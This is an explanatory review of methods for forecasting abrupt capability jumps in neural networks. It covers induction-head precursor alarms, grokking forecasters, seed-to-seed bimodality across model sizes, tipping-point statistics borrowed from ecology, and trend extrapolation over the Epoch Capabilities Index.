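In Howe's main experiment, thirty small transformers with identical settings and different seeds learned an artificial language in which each word depends on the previous one and passages often repeat. Howe also added the missing controls, 15 runs in which induction heads could not form. Ten of these networks saw the same language without repeated passages, and the other five had only one layer, while an induction head needs at least two.

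Howe's alarm is meant to warn of a jump in how well the network predicts repeated passages. It is triggered when a head in the first layer begins to attend to the previous word, because induction heads depend on a head that does this.

In the 30 runs, the event came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm preceded it by a median of 975 steps. Runs with earlier alarms almost always had earlier events, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, and in one run it went off 25 steps after the event. A high correlation can therefore come from detecting the event while it is happening, and Howe argues that studies should always report correlation and lead together.

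To turn the alarm into a forecast, Howe used 15 of the seeds to set an interval from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. For all of the other 15 seeds, the event fell inside that interval. Event times at these settings spanned 1,750 steps, so the alarm narrowed the uncertainty about a single run to 300 steps, about a sixth of that range.

Howe then applied the rule unchanged to new runs. It was right for all ten runs with a wider network and fewer repeated passages, and for nine of ten with a different artificial language. It gave no false alarms in the three blocked runs that accompanied each test.

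The fixed interval failed when Howe changed the pace of learning. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 0.843. Howe therefore replaced the fixed interval with a proportional rule, which puts the event between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. The event fell within that range in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

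The new rule is more general but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval of 1,375 steps, nearly as wide as the range of event times in the original 30 runs. Nobody has yet explained why the fraction is so stable.

### The trap language

The blocked runs in the first experiment were an easy test. Without repeated passages, attending to the previous word did not help the networks, so the component never formed. Howe therefore designed a harder test, using a language in which attending to the previous word also helps with ordinary prediction. In ten blocked runs on this language, the component formed between steps 650 and 4,400, and the alarm went off in all ten even though no induction head could form.

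The repaired rule requires the same test to show both that the component is present and that the network has begun to predict repeated passages slightly better. Either sign alone sometimes gave false alarms, but the two together gave none in the ten blocked runs on the trap language or the ten runs on the original language without repeats. In the ten unblocked trap runs, the rule put the events in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

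Howe reports no false alarms from the combined rule in a total of 33 blocked runs. With zero out of 33, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and with zero out of ten it could be as high as 26 per cent. The five single-layer networks add little evidence because they were very unlikely to set off an alarm. Howe's is still the only one of the four studies with controls designed to make its own signal fail.

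This is also the clearest case of successful prediction without critical slowing down. The alarm needs no estimate of fluctuations or recovery because one component has to exist before another can use it, whether or not the weights have settled. However, a researcher has to know the components of an ability in advance, and Howe acknowledges that for most abilities of concern nobody knows them.

The previous-word component also forms first in public language models. In five Pythia models, it had partly formed one checkpoint before induction heads appeared. In the first OLMo model, it was present after 8 billion tokens, and the ability crossed Howe's threshold at the next checkpoint, after 12 billion. In OLMo 2, it was present after 1 billion tokens, when the ability was still absent, and the ability had appeared by 21 billion. These checkpoints are too far apart to measure the lead well. The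 Pythia models Howe tested also have only one run per configuration, so they cannot show whether the alarm predicts differences between seeds.

### Warnings that need no knowledge of the mechanism

Early-warning statistics are appealing largely because they should work without detailed knowledge of the system. Howe tested more general signals of this sort on 466 grokking runs. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60 per cent of the delay before grokking. When Howe applied it to runs with an altered weight norm, its median lead dropped to zero. The alteration disrupted the measurements that had kept false alarms down.

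One set of arithmetic runs included networks that had developed much of the right internal structure but could not generalise. These networks showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before grokking. No forecaster Howe tried on this set could keep false alarms below 5 per cent.

Howe also tried a spectral probe that needed no labelled data. In a first validation, it gave a lead of 34,200 steps, the longest in the study. Howe then fixed the rule before repeating the test on new runs, where the probe gave false alarms in the controls. It had mostly been detecting the interventions Howe used to shift the timing of grokking, rather than grokking itself. Neither the commutator defect nor the spectral entropy has yet passed a comparable test.

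## Model families at increasing scale and successive releases

A scaling series is the natural evidence for predicting what a larger model will do before anyone trains it, since a precursor inside a training run can't help with that. Model size resembles a good control parameter in some respects. The researcher sets it from outside, it stays constant during each run, and larger models can do things that smaller ones of the same design cannot.

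No state passes from one model size to the next, because each model starts from its own random weights. Using the same seed would not connect them either. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the starting weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. A team could train the largest model first, or all of them at once on separate machines, and get the same results.

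Several ideas from tipping theory therefore lose their meaning along a scaling series. Driving speed is undefined because no time passes between two sizes, so a system cannot keep up or fall behind. Hysteresis, which makes the lake's condition depend on its past, does not apply either, because going down the series gives exactly the same models as going up. One can still calculate the autocorrelation between the scores of neighbouring sizes, but it only reflects how smoothly the score depends on size. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) similarly notes that analogies with phase transitions often describe a system changing over time, while research on large models mainly varies their size, data and training steps.

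### Sites along a gradient

Ecologists who lack long records often compare sites along a gradient, such as from dry to wet, to predict how one site would respond if its climate changed. This method, called space-for-time substitution, has a mixed record. Banet and Trexler (2013), in *Space-for-Time Substitution Works in Everglades Ecological Forecasting Models*, found that models fitted to differences between sites predicted how a small fish responds when its marsh dries out about as well as models fitted to changes over time. *Phenological responses to temperature are similar across spatial and temporal gradients* reports a similar agreement for the timing of seasonal events in plants.

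By contrast, *Divergent Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities of Forest Biomass to Climate* (Yang and Anderegg, 2026) found that biomass in the world's forests typically varied about ten times as much with a given difference in climate between neighbouring areas as with the same difference between years. The spatial and temporal estimates of this sensitivity were barely correlated.

One reason for such failures is that sites have a history. Roitberg and Shoshany (2017), in *Can spatial patterns along climatic gradients predict ecosystem responses to climate change?*, isolated the effect of history in a simulation of dryland plants. In one experiment, they started each rainfall level with plants scattered over 1 per cent of the land. In two others, they took a pattern that had settled at higher rainfall and lowered the rainfall in steps of 0.1 millimetres a day, letting the pattern settle after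 each step. At 0.8 millimetres a day, the fresh start produced separate patches, while the inherited patterns were still connected labyrinths. The difference mostly disappeared at lower rainfall.

A scaling series corresponds to the fresh starts, because each model is trained from scratch. This suits developers, who usually want to know what a larger model will do when they train it from scratch too. Inherited states would matter only if someone planned to enlarge a finished model.

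Another weakness of the ecological method does carry over, because models of different sizes differ in more than size, just as sites differ in more than rainfall. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained transformers with 4 to 268 million weights under many randomly chosen training settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9 per cent of the settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A researcher who tried four random settings at each size would have a 28 per cent chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance with the larger one. Some of the apparent benefit of scale would then come from easier tuning. The spread between settings also narrows with size, so variance across casually tuned runs would fall along the series regardless of any change in stability.

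### What one can measure at each size

Each model still has its own training run, and a researcher can measure how fast that run recovers from a disturbance. Comparing these rates across sizes can reveal a threshold even though no single run approaches it. Gning and Dohmatob's classifier is an example. The table gives the classifier's slowest recovery rate, calculated with the earlier formula, for networks with 400 training examples and different numbers of irrelevant features, d.

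| Irrelevant features d | Slowest relaxation time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4 |
| 225 | 16 |
| 324 | 100 |
| 360 | 380 |

Beyond the threshold at d = 400, the network can fit every training label from chance correlations and no longer learns the useful feature. Someone who had trained only the four networks in the table could anticipate the threshold from critical slowing down, even though the series has no driver. To look for this slowing in a real model family, a researcher would need to measure recovery time at the same stage of every run, in steps multiplied by the learning rate, because developers often use different learning rates for different sizes.

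The spread between seeds is also well defined at each size, and it may peak near a threshold. Ecologists have found similar peaks along gradients. In *Phase transition in a dryland shrub–grass ecosystem*, shrubs give way to grass where annual rainfall is between 180 and 250 millimetres, and the skewness of patch sizes rises rapidly in that range. Ecologists treat rising skewness at one site over time as an early-warning signal, but a rise along a gradient shows only where the transition lies, not whether any site is moving towards it.

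### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known claim of abrupt change with scale comes from Wei and colleagues (2022), who called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extending the trend from the smaller models could not have predicted it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and few-shot translation as examples. On such tasks, models scored no better than chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it.

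In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring rules could be creating the jumps, as in the earlier example of a ten-token answer. When they used smoother measures, such as the probability of each correct token, many of the jumps became gradual curves.

This explained much, but not everything. Zhao and colleagues cite the reply's own figure that 8 per cent of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, remained abrupt. Lourie and colleagues cite a later estimate that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve reliably with scale, and note that a careful choice of measure reduces the irregularity but does not remove it.

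Part of the irregularity may come from using size as the horizontal axis. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which abilities followed a model's loss on ordinary text more closely than its number of weights, and often appeared once the loss fell below some threshold. According to Lourie and colleagues, models trained on the same data have about the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size or design, so a small model trained for long enough can match a larger one. However, loss is not an external driver because it results from training, and size is not a driver that changes over time.

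### Seeds on either side of a threshold

Most scaling curves use one training run per model size, so an abrupt change in a curve could reflect either what models of that size can learn or what one run happened to learn. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by training small transformers from 200 seeds at each size. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

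At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some runs doing well and others failing almost completely. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. The share of runs with at least 20 per cent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs rose much more gradually. A scaling curve drawn from one seed could therefore look abrupt or smooth depending on the seed, even though every network had the same data and settings.

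One change was abrupt even in the whole distribution of runs. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes, but some did at three layers or, in a separate series, at two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at these sizes still failed, so the size at which a typical run succeeds can be well above the smallest size that can learn the task.

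The clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues recorded the highest loss on any token of the answer, which varies continuously, so they do not depend on strict scoring. They also took Qwen2.5 language models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer 80 times with different random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two clusters in both accuracy and loss, while the model with 1.5 billion weights consistently scored around or above chance.

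Such clusters produce a rise in variance that has nothing to do with slow recovery. Suppose that successful runs score 90 per cent, failed runs score 10 per cent, and a share p of runs succeeds. The variance between seeds is then

0.8² × p(1 − p)

which grows nearly 13-fold as p rises from 2 to 50 per cent, and falls again after that. A researcher who plotted it against size would see the variance climb towards the size at which most runs begin to succeed. Every run could meanwhile recover from disturbances as fast as before.

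The share of runs that succeed is a useful precursor, but measuring it takes many runs. If 5 per cent of runs succeed at some size, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of ten seeds will succeed. It takes 59 seeds for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Small models make this many runs practical, since compute grows with the square of model size if the amount of data grows in proportion. According to Lourie and colleagues, 64 runs at 134 million weights use as much compute as one run at a billion.

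### Do two peaks mean two stable states?

Ecologists often plot the most common states of many sites against rainfall and interpret two peaks at the same rainfall as two alternative stable states. In *The absence of alternative stable states in vegetation cover of northeastern India*, Sarania, Guttal and Tamma (2022) made such a plot, which they call a state diagram. They found a single peak at every rainfall level and concluded that the region has no alternative stable states at the scale they studied. Zhao and colleagues' histograms are the same kind of evidence, with seeds in place of sites and model size in place of rainfall. A fold would require two stable states on one side of the threshold, so it matters whether two peaks are enough to show that both states exist.

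They do not on their own. Noise can produce two peaks around a single equilibrium if it is weaker further away, as Ross, Laitinen and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing community dynamics from limited observations*, explain. A simple case is

dX = −X dt + σdW, with σ² = 4/(1 + X²)

The only equilibrium is X = 0, and without noise the system returns towards it after any disturbance. With noise, though, the system is most often near X = 1 and X = −1 in the long run, where it is about 37 per cent more likely to be than near zero. This happens because strong noise near the equilibrium keeps driving the system away, and it lingers further out, where the noise is weaker.

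Two peaks can also come from switching between growth and decline, or from a mixed population. De Michele and Accatino (2014), in *Tree Cover Bimodality in Savannas and Forests*, simulated 1,000 sites where trees grew in years without fire and declined in years with it. Fire was more likely where there were fewer trees. Tree cover across the sites had two peaks, although the model does not have two alternative stable states. In a variant, each site had a single peak, and the two peaks across sites came from mixing two kinds of site. *Tipping elements in the human intestinal ecosystem* raises the same possibility for gut bacteria that are either rare or abundant in most people, since people could fall into two groups by diet. Replicates with identical settings largely rule out a mixed population, which is an advantage of computer experiments over field surveys.

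For neural networks, the most likely alternative is that the low peak consists of runs that are slow to learn the task. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten runs with different seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. On a task that required repeating an earlier pattern, the probability of the correct token rose abruptly in each run that learned the task, but the step at which it rose varied widely. Larger models learned it earlier on average. All ten runs learned it at both 160 and 410 million weights, while some smaller models had not learned it when training ended.

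Baherwani and colleagues also copied attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, and the earlier network recovered most of the later performance. The ability had been delayed until a few attention heads learned the right pattern. In their artificial tasks, models with more heads learned the pattern sooner, which would explain why larger models tend to succeed sooner.

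Stopping every run at the same step can turn such variation into two peaks, one for runs that have learned the task and one for the rest. Suppose a run has a constant chance per step of learning the task, and half of all runs learn it within 200,000 steps. If training stops at step 143,000, as in Pythia, 39 per cent will have learned it. If a larger model needs half as long, 63 per cent will have. Most runs of the smaller model therefore fail and most runs of the larger one succeed, although all of them would succeed eventually. Zhao and colleagues required runs on their artificial tasks to converge on the training data, but this does not rule out the effect, because in grokking a model learns to generalise long after it has fitted the training data.

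| Explanation of the low peak | What failed runs would do if training continued |
|---|---|
| Slow learners | They would succeed one by one, and the peak would empty |
| A second stable state | They would stay, and small disturbances would decay |
| Noise that weakens away from the equilibrium | They would wander between the peaks in both directions |

The simplest test is therefore to keep training the failures at constant settings. Zhao and colleagues came close to this in one experiment, where they trained transformers for 600,000 steps on sentences that fitted two different grammar rules, then tested which rule each network had learned. Of 80 six-layer networks, most applied the correct rule every time, but some applied the wrong one every time. After so much training, this split looks more like two lasting solutions than a difference in learning speed, but the learning rate fell during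 these runs, which would also have slowed any late change.

Where runs are too expensive to extend, a method from Ross and colleagues could help by combining many short records to estimate the system's average rate of change and the noise at each state. In simulations with constant noise, 50 pairs of measurements were enough to detect two stable states in 71 to 89 per cent of cases, provided the time between paired measurements suited the system's speed. Two closely spaced checkpoints from each of 50 seeds would supply the same amount of data. But the method assumes that all records follow the same unchanging rules, so its results would be misleading if the networks were still learning.

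Even if there are two real stable states, the threshold size need not be a fold. Suppose a run succeeds whenever a number describing its starting weights is above some boundary, and this number follows a standard normal distribution. If the boundary falls from 2 to 0 to −2 as models grow, the share of successful runs rises from 2 to 50 to 98 per cent. The failed state can remain stable at every size, with an unchanged recovery rate, while fewer runs start close enough to end up in it. Showing whether that state is also weakening would require measuring recovery in failed runs.

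### Forecasting from smaller models

Forecasts across model sizes can be made without any of these stability measurements. One approach is to score small models finely enough to detect progress that ordinary tests miss. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduced PassUntil, which samples a model's answers to the same question until a fixed number, often one or two, are correct. Dividing that number by the number of attempts estimates the success rate. A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test of 100 questions, but PassUntil can distinguish it from one that is right once in 1,000.

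The method needs tasks where guessing almost never succeeds. With four multiple-choice options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, which hides small differences in ability. An estimate from a single question is also rough, with a relative error of about 70 per cent after two successes. The forecast therefore has to combine many questions.

Another approach is to train small models a little further on the task itself. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this with existing models in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, and the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. They varied the amount of extra training data and fitted a formula to predict where the ability would appear without extra training. On four standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic, common sense and grammar, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as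 much computing power would have the ability. If data grow in proportion to model size, four times the computing power means a model only twice as large.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a third option, using simpler tasks as proxies, and cites a finding that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. All these methods extrapolate a relationship between model size and performance, so they fail if the relationship changes beyond the observed range.

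Random error alone can also make a distant forecast unreliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws, each to a different sample of 128 runs with 4 to 34 million weights. The fits agreed near the data and diverged further from it, because each implied a different lowest possible loss. A forecaster can reduce this error with more runs or larger models. Extra data would not make early-warning statistics applicable to a scaling series, however, because one model in the series is not a later state of another.

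### Growing one model

A series of models would carry a state from one model to the next if each were grown from the one before. A researcher can add a hidden unit without changing the network's output by replacing an existing unit with two copies, each with half the original outgoing weight. The copies need slightly different weights or separate noise, because otherwise they would receive identical gradients and never diverge. The researcher would then train until the weights settle, add another unit, and repeat.

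Size would then come much closer to a control parameter, because it would change over time within one system. The researcher could stop the growth to apply the freezing test. If an ability still appeared afterward, training time would explain it better than size. Hysteresis would also be meaningful again, because the researcher could remove units one at a time after the ability appeared and check whether it survived at sizes where it had been absent during growth.

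Growing a network slowly takes many training steps. If the relevant direction of weight space has a relaxation time of 1,000 steps, and the researcher waits ten relaxation times after adding each unit, going from 100 to 200 units takes a million steps. Each unit adds 1 per cent or less to the width, which is reasonably gradual. Adding a layer is a much bigger change, and in Zhao and colleagues' addition task the first successes appeared when the network went from two layers to three. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so one could turn the addition of a layer into a continuous driver by multiplying the new layer's output by a factor g and raising g slowly from 0 to 1.

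Results from a grown series might not apply to ordinary models. In Roitberg and Shoshany's simulation, the inherited and fresh patterns differed at some rainfall levels, and a grown network could similarly retain solutions that a network of the same size would not find from a random start. The experiment would need to compare the grown networks with fresh ones of each size, trained for the same total number of steps. If the two groups agreed at every size, one could reasonably apply warnings from the grown series to ordinary scaling.

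### Successive releases

A series of public model releases over time fits the slow-driver assumptions even less well than a controlled model family does. Between two releases, a developer may change the data, network design, training methods and computing power all at once. Researchers cannot hold one of these constant afterwards, so the freezing test is impossible. Developers also choose what to release and when, so the series leaves out models that disappointed them.

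The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models on its frontier are those that had the highest score when they came out. In data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026, the frontier of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, has 13 points between September 2024 and June 2026. The frontier of earlier, non-reasoning models has ten points.

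The 13 points are not independent. Ten come from OpenAI, and o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro are versions of o3 and GPT-5, with scores less than half a point higher. Counting each pair once leaves 11. There are fewer if later models in the GPT-5 series reuse earlier weights, so ten independent points is a generous estimate. By the earlier formula, a variance estimated from ten points has an error of 47 per cent. Detecting a change in variance is harder, because it requires splitting the points into two groups. With five points in each, the variance would have to rise more than sixfold for the change to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

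The records are also unevenly spaced in time. The gaps between successive reasoning records range from 16 to 104 days, so autocorrelation from one record to the next has no fixed lag. The non-reasoning series is more uneven. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) highlights GPT-4's record, which was set in March 2023 and lasted almost a year.

One can still calculate the statistics. Subtracting Epoch AI's linear trend from the 13 scores leaves deviations with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Their autocorrelation from one record to the next is 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.28. Whether their variance appears to rise or fall depends on GPT-5 Pro, the middle point. The variance in the second half is 1.5 times that in the first if the second half includes GPT-5 Pro, and 0.9 times if that model is omitted.

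Scoring error alone could account for the deviations from the trend. Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for these scores are 4.7 points wide on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, at least as large as the scatter around the trend. The intervals are wider for later models, and imply that scoring variance is 60 per cent higher in the second half of the series than in the first. If the scatter grew, less precise measurement would be an obvious explanation. Selecting only records distorts the fluctuations further, because the series omits any release that scores below the current record.

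### Carry-over between releases

Some releases inherit weights or behaviour from earlier models. A developer can continue training an existing set of weights, which carries over the whole state, or use an older model's outputs to train a new one. The second method, distillation, passes on behaviour but not weights. In their Qwen2.5 experiments, Zhao and colleagues kept most of the trained weights and reset only two parts, which falls between a fresh start and full continuation.

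A simple model illustrates what partial carry-over would do to the statistics. Let D be a release's deviation from the trend, and suppose that a fraction c of it passes to the next release:

next D = cD + new variation

The autocorrelation between successive releases is c, and the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − c²). If developers began to reuse more of their earlier models and c rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the autocorrelation would triple and the variance would grow by half. Both early-warning statistics would rise because companies had changed how they build models, even though no equilibrium had lost stability.

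If a developer kept training a single set of weights for years on a slowly changing mixture of data, that model would come closest to the slowly driven lake of tipping theory. Its public releases would still be too far apart in time to show autocorrelation, but the developer could look for critical slowing down in the internal checkpoints.

### Extending a trend

Releases can support a simpler forecast, which extends the frontier and states how far new models usually fall from it. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year. Using data as of 1 September, it reaches 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 166 to 176. This forecast requires past progress to be a guide to future progress, but the models need not share a state or settle, and a line can be fitted to irregular release dates.

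The main risk is that the trend changes. Non-reasoning models had advanced by only 6 points a year. Extending their trend line from February 2025 to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. Progress sped up after developers changed how they train models, which produced reasoning models. Nothing suggests that the fluctuations in earlier scores would have changed before the speed-up.

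A smooth index is also a poor guide to any one ability. In a plain average of 40 benchmarks, a jump from 10 to 90 per cent on one benchmark raises the index by only two points. Baherwani and colleagues cite a theory that loss falls smoothly with scale because many such abrupt gains, each at a different scale, add up. If so, a forecaster could predict the index correctly for years without knowing which ability will appear next.
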